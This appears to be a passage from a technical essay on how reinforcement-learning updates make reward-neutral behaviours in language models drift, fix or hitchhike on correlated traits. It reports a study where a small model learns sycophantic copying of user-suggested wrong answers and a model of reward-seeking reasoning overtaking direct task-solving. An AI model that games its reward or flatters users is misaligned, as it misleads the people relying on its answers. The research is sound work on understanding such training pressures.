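A length penalty slowly but steadily lowers the frequency of a useless phrase. Without a penalty or a benefit, the expected change in frequency is zero at every level, including the one that an accident has just produced, so the frequency has no tendency to return to its old level.

### A fair game

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this situation to a gambler in a fair game. The gambler's expected fortune after the next round equals the fortune now, however much the gambler has already won or lost. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The logit x of a neutral behavior is a martingale, because every update has a mean of zero whatever x happens to be. Therefore

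mean of x after n more updates, given its present value = its present value.

Suppose x starts at 0 and one accidental reinforcement raises it to 0.025. The best forecast of x at the end of training then also rises from 0 to 0.025, no matter how many updates remain. On average, the agent keeps the full increase, just as a gambler who is ahead in a fair game is not due for a loss.

### How far noise moves the behavior

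Each update changes x by α(r − b)(a − p). Since the mean change is zero, its variance is the mean of its square. Let v be the mean of (r − b)². The other factor, (a − p)², equals (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p(1 − p). For a neutral behavior the two factors are independent, and

variance per update = α²v·p(1 − p).

With rewards of 0 or 1 and a baseline of 0.5, v is 0.25. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the variance per update is 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.000625. The changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add. After 1,000 updates the total variance is 0.625, so the standard deviation is about 0.8.

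| Learning rate α | Updates | Typical change in x | Range of p, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | at most 2.5 | at most 0.08 to 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

These figures are based on a constant p(1 − p) of 0.25. The value actually falls as p moves away from one half, which makes little difference in the shorter runs but makes the figure for 10,000 updates at α = 0.1 an upper limit. If a model had a thousand independent useless habits, each starting at 50 percent, roughly 300 of them would be outside the range from 31 to 69 percent after 1,000 updates at α = 0.1, although their average frequency would hardly have changed.

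Rare habits move less. At p = 0.01, the typical change in x after 1,000 updates is 0.16, which shifts the frequency from 1 percent to about 0.9 or 1.2 percent.

The learning rate sets two time scales. Over about 1/α updates, the period that Lattimore's small-step argument covers, noise typically moves x by only 0.08 at α = 0.1 and 0.025 at α = 0.01. Over about 1/α² updates, it moves x by √v/2, or 0.25, whatever the learning rate. Halving α doubles the time the model needs to learn something useful but quadruples the time random drift needs to change a useless habit. The argument that accidental habits last depends on the longer time scale, so both arguments can hold at different points in the same training run.

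*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the noise from sampling only a few rollouts per prompt in GRPO to genetic drift, the chance variation in a gene's frequency in a finite population. In the paper's equation, the variance of the sampling noise has the same factor p(1 − p), so the noise vanishes when a behavior always or never occurs.

GRPO also affects the noise because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In any group with both right and wrong answers, the squared advantages then average 1, so v is 1 however accurate the model has become. In a group where every answer is right, all the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the model. At a success rate of 99 percent, about 8 percent of groups of eight contain a failure, so v averages about 0.08. Subtracting the success rate as a baseline, without the division,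 would give 0.01. Random drift under GRPO therefore slows as the model masters its training problems, but by less than it would without the division.

It is hard to say which row of the table fits a language model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives typical learning rates as below 0.0001, but those rates apply to the model's weights. The α in the one-logit rule sets how far an update moves the logit, and small changes to millions of weights can move a logit much further than a small change to one weight.

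Accuracy is also a poor measure of random drift. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with a reward that was equally likely to be 1 for correct and incorrect answers. After 1,410 steps, accuracy averaged over five runs was 13.4 percent, 0.6 points above the starting model. This fits an expected change of zero. But an average over five runs and 594 test problems would look much the same if many individual habits had moved far in different directions.

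### Steps that shrink and steps that don't

If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, as Robbins and Monro require, a neutral behavior settles at a level set by chance, as in the earlier example with steps of 1/n. The total variance of x is then finite, so by a standard theorem on martingales, x settles at a finite value with probability one, and p therefore settles strictly between 0 and 1.

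A finite training run has a similar effect. If the learning rate declines linearly from 0.1 to 0 over 10,000 updates, the sum of its squares is a third of what it would be at a constant 0.1, so the upper limit on the typical change in x falls from 2.5 to 1.4. The phrase stays at whatever frequency it had reached when training ended.

With a constant learning rate and noise in the reward, x never converges. A martingale whose steps have a maximum size either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. For x to converge, its steps would have to shrink to zero. But at any finite x, p is strictly between 0 and 1, and with a baseline of 0.5 every update moves x by at least half of α times the smaller of p and 1 − p. So x swings without limit and passes its starting value again and again. *Small steps no more* proves a related lemma that the agent keeps sampling at least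 two actions forever at any constant learning rate. The proof doesn't use the paper's no-ties assumption.

In this sense a neutral behavior does return to where it started, but it doesn't stay there, and the average wait for a return is infinite. The factor p(1 − p) is small near p = 0 and p = 1, so x moves slowly at the extremes and quickly through the middle. If one treats the path as continuous, the probability of the less common choice typically falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of updates. At α = 0.1 and v = 0.25, that probability is about one in a thousand after a million updates. The model would go through long periods of nearly always writing the phrase or almost never writing it, with an occasional reversal.

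### Fixation

The outcome is different if the agent adjusts p directly. The oldest method of this kind is the linear reward-inaction rule, which came from mathematical psychology and which engineers later developed independently for simple learning machines called learning automata. After a success, the agent moves p a fraction γ of the way toward what it has just done,

p ← p + γ(a − p),

and after a failure it leaves p alone. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, describe the rule in terms of two traders who share an investment fund. Each day the owners pick one trader at random, with a probability equal to that trader's share, and check the day's results. If the results are outstanding, the trader receives a fraction γ of the other trader's share.

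Suppose the two traders are equally good, and each has outstanding results with probability s. The expected change in p is then zero, so the average of p over many funds stays at its starting value p₀. The average of p(1 − p) does not stay the same. A success leaves the mean of p unchanged but increases the mean of p² by γ²p(1 − p), so each day

mean of p(1 − p) → (1 − sγ²) × mean of p(1 − p).

With a constant γ, the average of p(1 − p) shrinks to zero. Since p(1 − p) is zero only when p is 0 or 1, one trader ends up with the whole fund, which is fixation in the strict sense. The average of p is still p₀, so the probability that the first trader gets the fund is p₀.

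At s = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the average of p(1 − p) halves about every 140 days. At γ = 0.01, halving takes about 13,900 days, as the 1/γ² time scale suggests. If a model used this rule for a thousand independent useless phrases, each starting at a frequency of 1 percent, it would on average end up always writing ten of them and never writing the rest.

A smaller step makes the agent less likely to fix on a worse action, but only delays fixation when the actions are equally good. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) note in *Reinforcement Learning* that a small enough step makes fixing on the wrong action as unlikely as one wishes. Lamberton and colleagues give a bound. Suppose two traders start with equal shares, and one succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The worse trader then wins the fund with a probability of at most about 6 percent at γ = 0.01 and 0.6 percent at γ =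 0.001. When the traders are equally good, the first trader's chance of winning is p₀ at every constant γ.

Shrinking steps can also leave p between 0 and 1 under this rule. If the squares of the steps have a finite sum, the factors 1 − sγₙ² multiply to a number above zero, so the average of p(1 − p) does not shrink to zero and some runs must settle strictly between 0 and 1. Lamberton and colleagues show that all runs do so with steps of 1/(n + 1). With steps of 1/(n + 1)^0.75, which shrink more slowly, some runs end at 0, some at 1 and some in between.

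Practical algorithms usually adjust logits, but that alone doesn't rule out fixation. The natural policy gradient, a faster variant of the ordinary method, divides the step in the one-logit model by p(1 − p). Suppose every attempt earns a reward of 1, the baseline is 0, and the behavior occurs many times in a row. Under the ordinary rule, x rises by α(1 − p) each time, so after n repetitions the chance of omitting the behavior has fallen only to about 1/(αn). These chances add up to infinity as n grows, so the agent is certain to omit the behavior eventually. Under the natural gradient, x rises by α/p, which is at least α, so the chance falls at least as fast as e^(−αn). The sum is then finite, so the agent may repeat the behavior forever.

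Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, simulated the natural gradient with a baseline of −1 on two actions, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. They made 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The share of runs that converged to the unrewarded action was 5 percent at the lowest rate, 14 percent at the middle rate and 22 percent at the highest. Baselines between 0 and 1 prevented this, even though changing the baseline doesn't change the expected update. A low baseline makes almost every sampled action more likely, good or bad, so the agent commits quickly. If an unrewarded action can win out this way, a harmless phrase should become a habit by accident at least as easily.

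Mei and colleagues point out that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, so neither the ordinary rule nor the natural gradient describes them exactly. The ordinary rule is the more cautious basis for claiming that accidentally reinforced behaviors last, since it produces long stays near the extremes without fixation.

### The Pólya urn

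Probability theorists have a standard model of pure accidental reinforcement. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. Neither color is better than the other, but each draw makes the drawn color more likely next time.

If the urn holds N balls and the red share is X, the expected number of red balls after the next draw is NX + X. Dividing by the new total, N + 1, gives X again, so the share is a martingale. Because it also stays between 0 and 1, it must settle. The probability of drawing red, red, black in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders are equally likely, so the probability of two reds in three draws is 1/4. The probabilities of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely,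 and the share the urn settles at is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

Pemantle (2007) notes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept this random limit. Researchers in several fields have rediscovered it, and economists call it "lock-in." Lamberton and colleagues show that the urn is the special case of the reward-inaction rule where every choice succeeds and the step size is 1 divided by the number of balls after the draw.

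Early accidents matter more when each draw changes the urn's share more. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each color typically settles within about 3.5 percentage points of one half, because a single added ball changes the share very little. Adding more balls per draw makes the final share more variable. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) gives a short proof for any number of added balls. If an urn starts with one ball of each color and gains ten at each draw, its final share is below 10 percent or above 90 percent about four times in five. Large updates at the start of training should likewise leave neutral behaviors more scattered than the same updates made in smaller steps.

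### Several correct answers

An early lead tends to grow when equally good answers compete with worse ones, as the earlier discussion of ties showed, but not in the urn or the one-logit model. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives this effect for GRPO. If two correct answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected change in the logarithm of p₁/p₂ is proportional to p₁ − p₂, so the more common answer tends to increase its lead. The paper also reports a small simulation in which a learner chose from a list of outputs, three of them correct. When all outputs started equally likely, sampling noise gave one correct answer a lead, and training then concentrated on that answer.

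The derivation assumes that a correct answer has a positive advantage. In GRPO, that advantage falls to zero in any group without a wrong answer, so the lead stops growing on a prompt once the model no longer makes mistakes on it. The degree of concentration depends on how many wrong answers the model produces before then. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a stronger result for the case of several correct answers and a worse alternative. With small enough steps and no KL penalty, REINFORCE or GRPO ends up giving all the probability to a single answer.

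Geodesic, a research group, simulated two equally rewarded actions and a third with a lower reward. Runs that started with equal chances of the two better actions ended with very different mixtures of them, and larger batches with a lower learning rate reduced the spread. Geodesic is interested in whether a model completes a task to help or to get a high score, a difference that doesn't affect the reward. Geodesic warns that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

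### A weak pull in an urn

A small change to the urn makes the share return to one half. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colors but more of the color drawn, for example 1,000 of that color and one of the other. If the red share is X, the new balls are on average a fraction (1000X + 1 − X)/1001 red, which differs from X by (1 − 2X)/1001. Each draw therefore tends to lower the red share when it is above one half and raise it when it is below. Pemantle gives a theorem that the share converges to one half with probability one.

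But the convergence is very slow. By the growth rate in Pemantle's survey, the distance from one half shrinks like n^(−2/1001), so halving it takes more than 10^150 times as many draws. Over any feasible number of draws, the urn's proportions would appear fixed. A claim that a behavior eventually returns is therefore of little use without an estimate of how long that takes.

### The KL penalty

The most direct pull back in language-model training is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For one yes-or-no behavior with reference probability q, the penalty is β times

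p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Let x_ref be the logit of q. Differentiating with respect to x gives p(1 − p)(x − x_ref), so the penalty adds

−αβ·p(1 − p)(x − x_ref)

to the expected change in x. This is negative above the reference value and positive below it, so x is no longer a martingale.

Close to the reference, p(1 − p) is nearly constant and the calculation is simple. The pull removes a fraction αβp(1 − p) of the distance x − x_ref at each update, and so about twice that fraction of its variance. The noise adds α²v·p(1 − p). These balance when

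variance of x = αv/(2β).

The factor p(1 − p) cancels. With α = 0.1, β = 0.1 and v = 0.25, the variance is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. A phrase with a reference frequency of 50 percent would then mostly stay between 41 and 59 percent, however long training lasted. The return time, 1/(αβp(1 − p)), is 400 updates. About 37 percent of an accidental push remains after 400 updates and about 8 percent after 1,000, so the push washes out in the strong sense, within a single run.

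The spread depends on the ratio of α to β, while the return time depends on their product. With both set to 0.001, the long-run spread is again 0.35, but the return time is four million updates. In a run of only 10,000 updates, neither the noise nor the penalty would affect the phrase much.

A weak penalty may not hold the behavior near the reference. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5, which is far too wide to treat p(1 − p) as constant. A fuller calculation for a phrase with a reference frequency of one half shows that when αv/(2β) is greater than 2, the frequency spends most of its time away from the reference, around one level near 1 or another near 0, because x moves slowly at the extremes, as it does without a penalty. At α = 0.1 and v = 0.25, this happens when β is below about 0.006.

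Rad and colleagues also describe the penalty as a restoring force and find the same resting point. When the reward doesn't distinguish good answers from bad, any positive β brings the expected path back to the reference probability. In their equation, the pull on the logit doesn't weaken when the probability is near 0 or 1, as it does under the plain gradient, so it would bring an extreme habit back faster.

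The penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model, so it preserves any useless habit the reference model already had. It also limits useful behaviors. If a phrase raises the success rate by Δ, reward and penalty balance at x = x_ref + Δ/β. With Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a phrase that began at 50 percent levels off at 88 percent, even though always writing it would earn more reward.

### The entropy bonus

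An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being random, usually to keep it exploring. For a yes-or-no behavior, a bonus of weight τ adds −ατ·p(1 − p)x to the expected change. This is the KL penalty's pull with x_ref set to 0, so it draws p toward one half wherever the behavior started. A useless phrase that began at a frequency of 5 percent would become more common. The bonus therefore prevents accidents from hardening into fixed habits but doesn't restore the behavior's original frequency.

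With many possible answers, the bonus favors an even spread over all of them, including the wrong ones. Lochab and colleagues state that if the bonus is small enough, the single best policy is an even mixture of only the correct answers. Strictly, this holds only in the limit as τ goes to zero. At any positive τ, the best policy gives each wrong answer e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. At τ = 0.1 this factor is only about 0.000045, but if there were three correct answers and a million wrong ones, the wrong answers would together get 94 percent of the probability. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also notes that an entropy bonus increases variety but reduces correctness, and this example is an extreme case.

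Lochab and colleagues propose a method that largely avoids this drawback by penalizing only uneven probabilities among correct answers. They tested it on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On one set of competition problems, it raised the share solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points, and it made the equations in correct solutions up to 45 percent more varied. This method also pulls the model toward an even split, which may differ from the mixture it started with.

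### Training without a KL penalty

Several recent experiments omit the KL penalty. Hao and colleagues drop it from GRPO, citing earlier findings that this improves performance and broadens exploration, and train models of up to 14 billion parameters without it. Rad and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero to study the effect of reward alone, and Lochab and colleagues do the same in all their experiments. These are research papers, and two of them dropped the penalty partly to simplify the analysis, so they are weak evidence about how companies train their largest models.

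A researcher who sets β to zero for a clean experiment can restore the penalty in a model meant for use, but a developer who finds that the penalty lowers performance has a reason to leave it out permanently. The same pull that limits useful changes would also have brought neutral behaviors back. In Hao and colleagues' version of GRPO, the objective contains only the clipped reward term, so a phrase that doesn't affect reward has no explicit pull toward its old frequency.

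## Whether the behavior is really irrelevant to reward

Random drift alone determines what happens to a behavior only if the behavior is reward-neutral, and many behaviors that seem irrelevant to reward may not be. A phrase can lower reward slightly, or it can appear mostly in good answers without making them good. A behavior that doesn't cause reward may still be correlated with it, and the expected change in the behavior's frequency is zero only when that correlation is zero.

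The one-logit formula already implies this. The expected change in x is αp(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average rewards with and without the behavior. The part after α is the covariance of the behavior and the reward, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, so

expected change in x = α × covariance of behavior and reward.

The formula contains nothing about why they go together.

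### Small costs

Suppose a phrase lowers the average reward by a small amount c. Its expected change is then −αc·p(1 − p) per sample. After n samples, the cost has lowered x by about αcn·p(1 − p), while noise has typically moved x by α√(vn·p(1 − p)) in one direction or the other, where v is again the mean of (r − b)². The two are equal when

n = v/(c²·p(1 − p)).

The learning rate cancels because it multiplies both. Batch size doesn't matter either, because 10,000 samples can be split into 10,000 updates of one rollout each or 100 updates of 100 rollouts each. The thresholds for v = 0.25 are as follows.

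| Cost of the phrase, c | Samples needed if p is near 50 percent | Samples needed if p is near 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | about 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | about 25 million |

Even at the threshold, the phrase would be more common than at the start in about one run in six. Four times as many samples would reduce this to about one in forty-four.

These numbers make the argument that training stops too soon more precise. If a phrase lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, reward would make it less common in a long enough run, but for the first million samples luck has more influence than the drop in accuracy. The same is true of a phrase that raises accuracy by a tenth of a point. Fewer samples are needed when the reward is less noisy. If the model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the baseline is accurate, v is 0.09, and the effect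 of a 0.01 drop in accuracy outweighs luck after 3,600 samples instead of 10,000.

The learning rate doesn't affect the threshold, but it determines how far the phrase's frequency has moved by then. At α = 0.001, a penalty of 0.01 lowers the frequency only from 50 to 49.4 percent over 10,000 samples, and noise shifts it by about as much. At α = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.001, noise would push the frequency close to 0 or 100 percent long before the millionth sample. The factor p(1 − p) would then be small, so the penalty's effect would take even longer to show.

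### Traits that come with good answers

If a phrase correlates with higher reward at a given point in a rollout, it must also help cause that reward, because the model chooses at random whether to write the phrase there. But many traits, such as a formal tone, belong to a whole answer rather than a single choice.

Suppose a model solves 80 percent of problems when it works carefully and 40 percent when it works quickly. Of its answers, 40 percent are careful and formal, 10 percent careful and casual, 10 percent quick and formal, and 40 percent quick and casual. For a given method, tone makes no difference to success. Yet formal answers are right 72 percent of the time and casual ones 48 percent.

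If the model chooses a method before a tone, training has no expected direct effect on the choice of tone. Formal answers still become more common through hitchhiking, because training favors the careful method and most careful answers are formal. If the model chooses a tone first and the tone influences the method, formality does raise reward under the current policy, even though no grader scores it.

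Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare the effect to breeding. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues show that George Price's 1970 formula for such changes in a population also holds for a language model in training.

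The derivation takes three steps. Give every output a trait score s, for example 1 if it is formal and 0 if it is casual, and let T be the average score under the current policy. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an output, so that ω = 1.1 means 10 percent more likely. The average score after the update is the average of ωs under the old policy, because each output now counts ω times as much as before. The new probabilities still add up to 1, so the old-policy average of ω is 1. (This assumes that the update makes no output possible that was impossible before.) Therefore

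change in T = mean of ωs − (mean of ω) × (mean of s) = covariance of ω and s.

In the example, suppose one update makes every careful answer 10 percent more likely and every quick answer 10 percent less likely. The share of formal answers rises from 50 percent (40 + 10) to 53 percent (44 + 9). This increase of 0.03 equals the covariance.

The full equation has a second term, the mean of ωΔs, where Δs is the change an update makes to the score of a fixed output. This term is zero for any trait that a reader could judge from the text, such as formality, because the score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote the text. The term matters for traits measured inside the model, because the same text can produce different internal activity after an update.

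Price's equation holds exactly for any update, so it can't by itself distinguish hitchhiking from random drift. If a neutral phrase spreads by chance, the covariance of ω and s is still positive, because ω describes what the update did, not what the reward favored. Soubki and colleagues count an untargeted trait as a hitchhiker whenever this covariance sums to a nonzero value over training, a definition that would include random drift. Telling the two apart requires checking the correlation between the trait and the reward, or repeating the training. Hitchhiking should push a trait the same way in every run that starts from the same model, while random drift should push it up in some runs and down in others.

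### Outputs that share features

A second route to hitchhiking goes through the network's weights. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simple policy in which every output has a list of features and training adjusts one weight per feature. If P(y) is the probability of an output y and A(y) its advantage, then under exact policy-gradient training the logit of y changes at the rate

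P(y)·A(y)·‖y‖² + the sum, over every other output z, of P(z)·A(z)·⟨z, y⟩.

Here ‖y‖² is the squared length of y's feature list, and ⟨z, y⟩ measures the overlap between the features of z and y. The first part comes from y itself, while the second comes entirely from y's similarity to other outputs.

Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 0.8, 0.125 and 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so the third output has an advantage of zero and its own term in the formula is zero. If its features overlap with those of the best output by 0.4 and not at all with those of the worst, its logit still rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, which is enough to raise its probability too. If it overlapped with both by 0.4, the two contributions would cancel. An output therefore becomes more likely when it resembles good outputs more than bad ones.

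The calculation that supports accidents averaging out ignored side effects between choices, such as this one. Shang and colleagues assume exact gradients, with no sampling noise, so more rollouts per update or smaller steps would not remove the effect. Their policy is much simpler than a language model's, where nobody can easily list the features that two phrases share. The formula means that the expected change for a neutral phrase in a neural network need not be zero, though it doesn't make hitchhiking likely for any particular phrase.

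### A simulation and a small language model

Soubki and colleagues first trained a tabular policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Each pair also either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. They could make the trait more common among good actions, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality. They ran 2,000 GRPO updates without clipping or a KL penalty, each on 64 prompts with eight actions sampled per prompt.

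The rewards were the same in every version, and only the trait differed. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with poor quality. The curve from Price's equation had to match the measured one, because both sides of the equation can be computed exactly for a tabular policy. The useful result is the direction of change. Averaging over 512 prompts, each with its own logits, also hides random drift, since a trait that gains by luck on one prompt may lose on another. The simulation shows that correlation with quality is enough to move a trait, but it doesn't measure how large that effect is compared with luck for a single habit.

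Their second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a form of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The model had to solve arithmetic problems such as (36 + 22) × 6 and choose among four answers. The prompt also contained a suggestion, such as "My guess is B." Only a correct answer earned a reward, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the version of the training, and one further version had no suggestion. Each version had three runs, each with 100 updates and 12,800 responses.

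Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking the model each of 512 questions twice, suggesting a different wrong answer each time. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer than when it suggested the other one. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
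|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0 of 3 |
| 10 percent | 0 of 3 |
| 25 percent | 0 of 3 |
| 50 percent | 1 of 3 |
| 75 percent | 2 of 3 |
| 90 percent | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time carries no information. Suggestions with accuracy up to that level had almost no effect on the trained models. Above it, five of nine runs produced models that copied the suggestion almost every time. Price's equation, estimated from sampled responses, matched the average measured change to within 0.016 in every version.

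Copying the suggestion does raise reward at first, however, like the loan-application phrases and unlike a fox's floppy ears. A model that can't yet do the sum is right a quarter of the time if it guesses and half the time if it copies, because the suggestion is right half the time. The suggestion isn't part of the reward rule, but copying it increases reward until the model's own arithmetic becomes more accurate.

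At the 50 percent level, one of the three runs became a near-complete copier, even though doing the arithmetic would have earned about twice as much reward as copying. The arithmetic was learnable, since the models trained without suggestions reached 99 percent accuracy. The correlation between copying and reward made the habit possible, but whether a run developed it seems to have depended on that run's particular questions and samples. Three runs per version are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a hundred updates are too few to know whether the copying would have lasted.

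### When the trait stops changing

Hitchhiking requires some outputs to receive more reward than others. Under GRPO, a prompt whose rollouts are all correct produces no update. Once the model reliably solves all its training prompts, ω is 1 for every output and the covariance is zero for every trait. In the example of formal and casual answers, suppose training removes the quick method and keeps the two kinds of careful answer in the same ratio. Formal answers end at 80 percent, and their share stops changing because no failures are left. If the model instead learned to make quick answers equally reliable, the share of formal answers would stop at whatever level it had reached by then.

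On solved problems, GRPO stops updates entirely, including the random drift that can continue when the expected change is zero. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, a model that always succeeds still receives an advantage of 0.5 on every rollout, so it keeps drifting. Caleb Biddulph's claim that leftover reasoning is "ossified forever" therefore fits GRPO on solved problems better than it fits the plain rule, at least while training includes no other prompts that could alter the same weights.

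This can happen even when the model hasn't solved the task. A model that always copies the suggestion gives the same answer in all eight rollouts, so they are all right or all wrong, and the advantages are zero in both cases. The model therefore stops learning even if it answers half the prompts incorrectly. If each rollout had a 1 percent chance of departing from the suggestion, about 8 percent of groups would contain at least one departure. If the departing answer were the only correct one in its group, its advantage would be about 2.6 under GRPO's usual scaling, which would push the model strongly away from copying. A copying habit can therefore stay nearly unchanged for a long time and still be easy to disrupt.

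A further experiment by Soubki and colleagues suggests that traits usually level off for some reason other than the task being solved. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 internal features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's activity. Before training, five of the features had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers, five had the strongest negative correlations, and five had almost none. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so a fixed text always got the same feature scores.

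Features that went with correct answers generally rose and features that went with wrong ones generally fell, but nearly all of this change happened in the first three to five updates. Accuracy on the training problems kept improving, from about 16 percent in the first batches to 63 percent in the last, so the covariance between the features and reward must have shrunk while the model still had plenty to learn. The features may have marked something that the model soon did every time, such as finishing with a properly stated answer, and a trait that all outputs share equally can't covary with reward. Soubki and colleagues measured the features' correlation with reward only at the start, so the features may also have lost that correlation as the model improved.

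In another version, training could change every layer. The measured changes in the ten correlated features had an average spread of 0.171, compared with 0.019 for the five uncorrelated ones. Even the small changes don't look random, because they were similar in two runs. Over the first three updates, the shift toward different outputs lowered one uncorrelated feature by 0.048 in one run and 0.041 in another, and a second by 0.059 and 0.055. The correlations likely missed this effect because they pooled all the questions, whereas GRPO responds only to differences between answers to the same question. A feature can be more common on hard questions and also more common in the better answers to each question, and the two effects can cancel in the pooled correlation.

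The second term of Price's equation also has an effect in this version. For one feature, training made outputs that contained it more common, which raised its level by about 0.10, but the same texts came to activate it less, which lowered it by about 0.15. Someone who saw only the small net fall might have concluded that training was selecting against the feature.

### What the model starts with

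Some AI safety researchers apply the same reasoning to cognitive patterns, meaning any computations inside a model that influence what it does. Under their behavioral selection model, reinforcement learning strengthens a cognitive pattern to the extent that the behavior it produces leads to reinforcement. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends describing language models in these terms because a vocabulary that matches how training works may lead to better predictions.

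In the behavioral selection model, the outcome also depends on how the AI behaved before reinforcement learning. Reward can strengthen only what the AI does at least occasionally, and earlier training on text still largely determines how current models behave. Suppose that, under the one-logit rule with α = 0.1, a pattern raises the success rate by 0.3 for the first 1,000 attempts and makes no difference afterwards. On the average path, a pattern that starts at 20 percent reaches about 95 percent, while one that starts at 1 percent reaches only 1.4 percent, even though the reward favored both equally. Geodesic's simulations of tied actions also showed strong effects of the starting point, so Geodesic studies the state of models just before heavy reinforcement learning.

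*Physics of RL* expresses the behavioral selection model in equations. It divides rollouts into those in which the model being trained reasons explicitly about how to get a high reward and those in which it just does the task. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with use and can in principle become perfect. In a single training environment, reward-seeking reasoning can take over if it starts out more successful and the direct approach doesn't catch up too fast. It can also take over from an equal start if its success rate improves faster.

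When training spans many environments, the outcome depends on how well each kind of skill carries over from one environment to another. If reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as the direct skills, more varied training makes it more likely to win, even if it starts out very rare. The essay acknowledges that it unrealistically assumes all rollouts fall into just two kinds and that the two skills don't transfer to each other. Its simulations contain no language model, so the prediction about varied training remains a hypothesis. But the equations show how a pattern could spread widely without luck and then lose its advantage once both approaches succeed every time.

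Researchers have begun to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and for quantifying the training pressures responsible. Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework across different training pipelines and models. The stated aims are to give researchers a common way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that dominate the discussion, and to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address them.

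Together these works support a third position in the dispute, that most untargeted behaviors rise or fall because they are correlated with reward, rather than averaging out or surviving by luck. A behavior spreads if its covariance with reward is positive and fades if it is negative. The internal features fit this view, as does the loan-approval experiment, where training tended to make the model cite an attribute more often if citing it had correlated with correct recommendations beforehand. A formal tone that spreads with careful reasoning is accidental in the sense that nobody intended it, but a second run from the same starting model would probably produce it again.

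The evidence for "most" is still weak. It comes from short runs on small models, and in the largest of these experiments the researchers chose ten of the fifteen features because they were strongly correlated with reward. Nobody has drawn a random sample of a model's habits and counted how many changed because of covariance with reward and how many because of noise. Covariance also doesn't determine the outcome when two behaviors earn the same reward, or when a run happens to find one of two high-reward strategies first, as the split among the copying runs suggests.

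If covariance is the cause, developers can change it. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. In the example of formal and casual answers, the average reward for formal answers starts 0.24 higher. A penalty of 0.1 reduces this lead to 0.14, so formality still spreads at first. The original lead disappears as the quick method does, leaving only the penalty, which then reduces formality. A developer who checked early in training might wrongly conclude that the penalty had failed.

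Under GRPO, a small penalty can become much stronger once the task is solved. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are right and four of them are formal. Their rewards then differ only by the penalty, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation gives the formal answers an advantage of −1 and the others +1, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. Correctness no longer adds noise to the rewards, so the threshold of a million samples for a penalty of 0.001 no longer applies. The same holds for an unplanned penalty, such as a slight one for length. A trait is therefore frozen only if it leaves the rewards in a group exactly equal.

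## Whether the update rule is unbiased: training on random rewards

When the reward is a coin flip, every behavior is reward-neutral because none correlates with the reward. On average, the plain policy gradient favors no behavior over another in this case. Training on random rewards therefore tests whether the algorithms used in practice favor some behaviors.

### Gains from a coin flip

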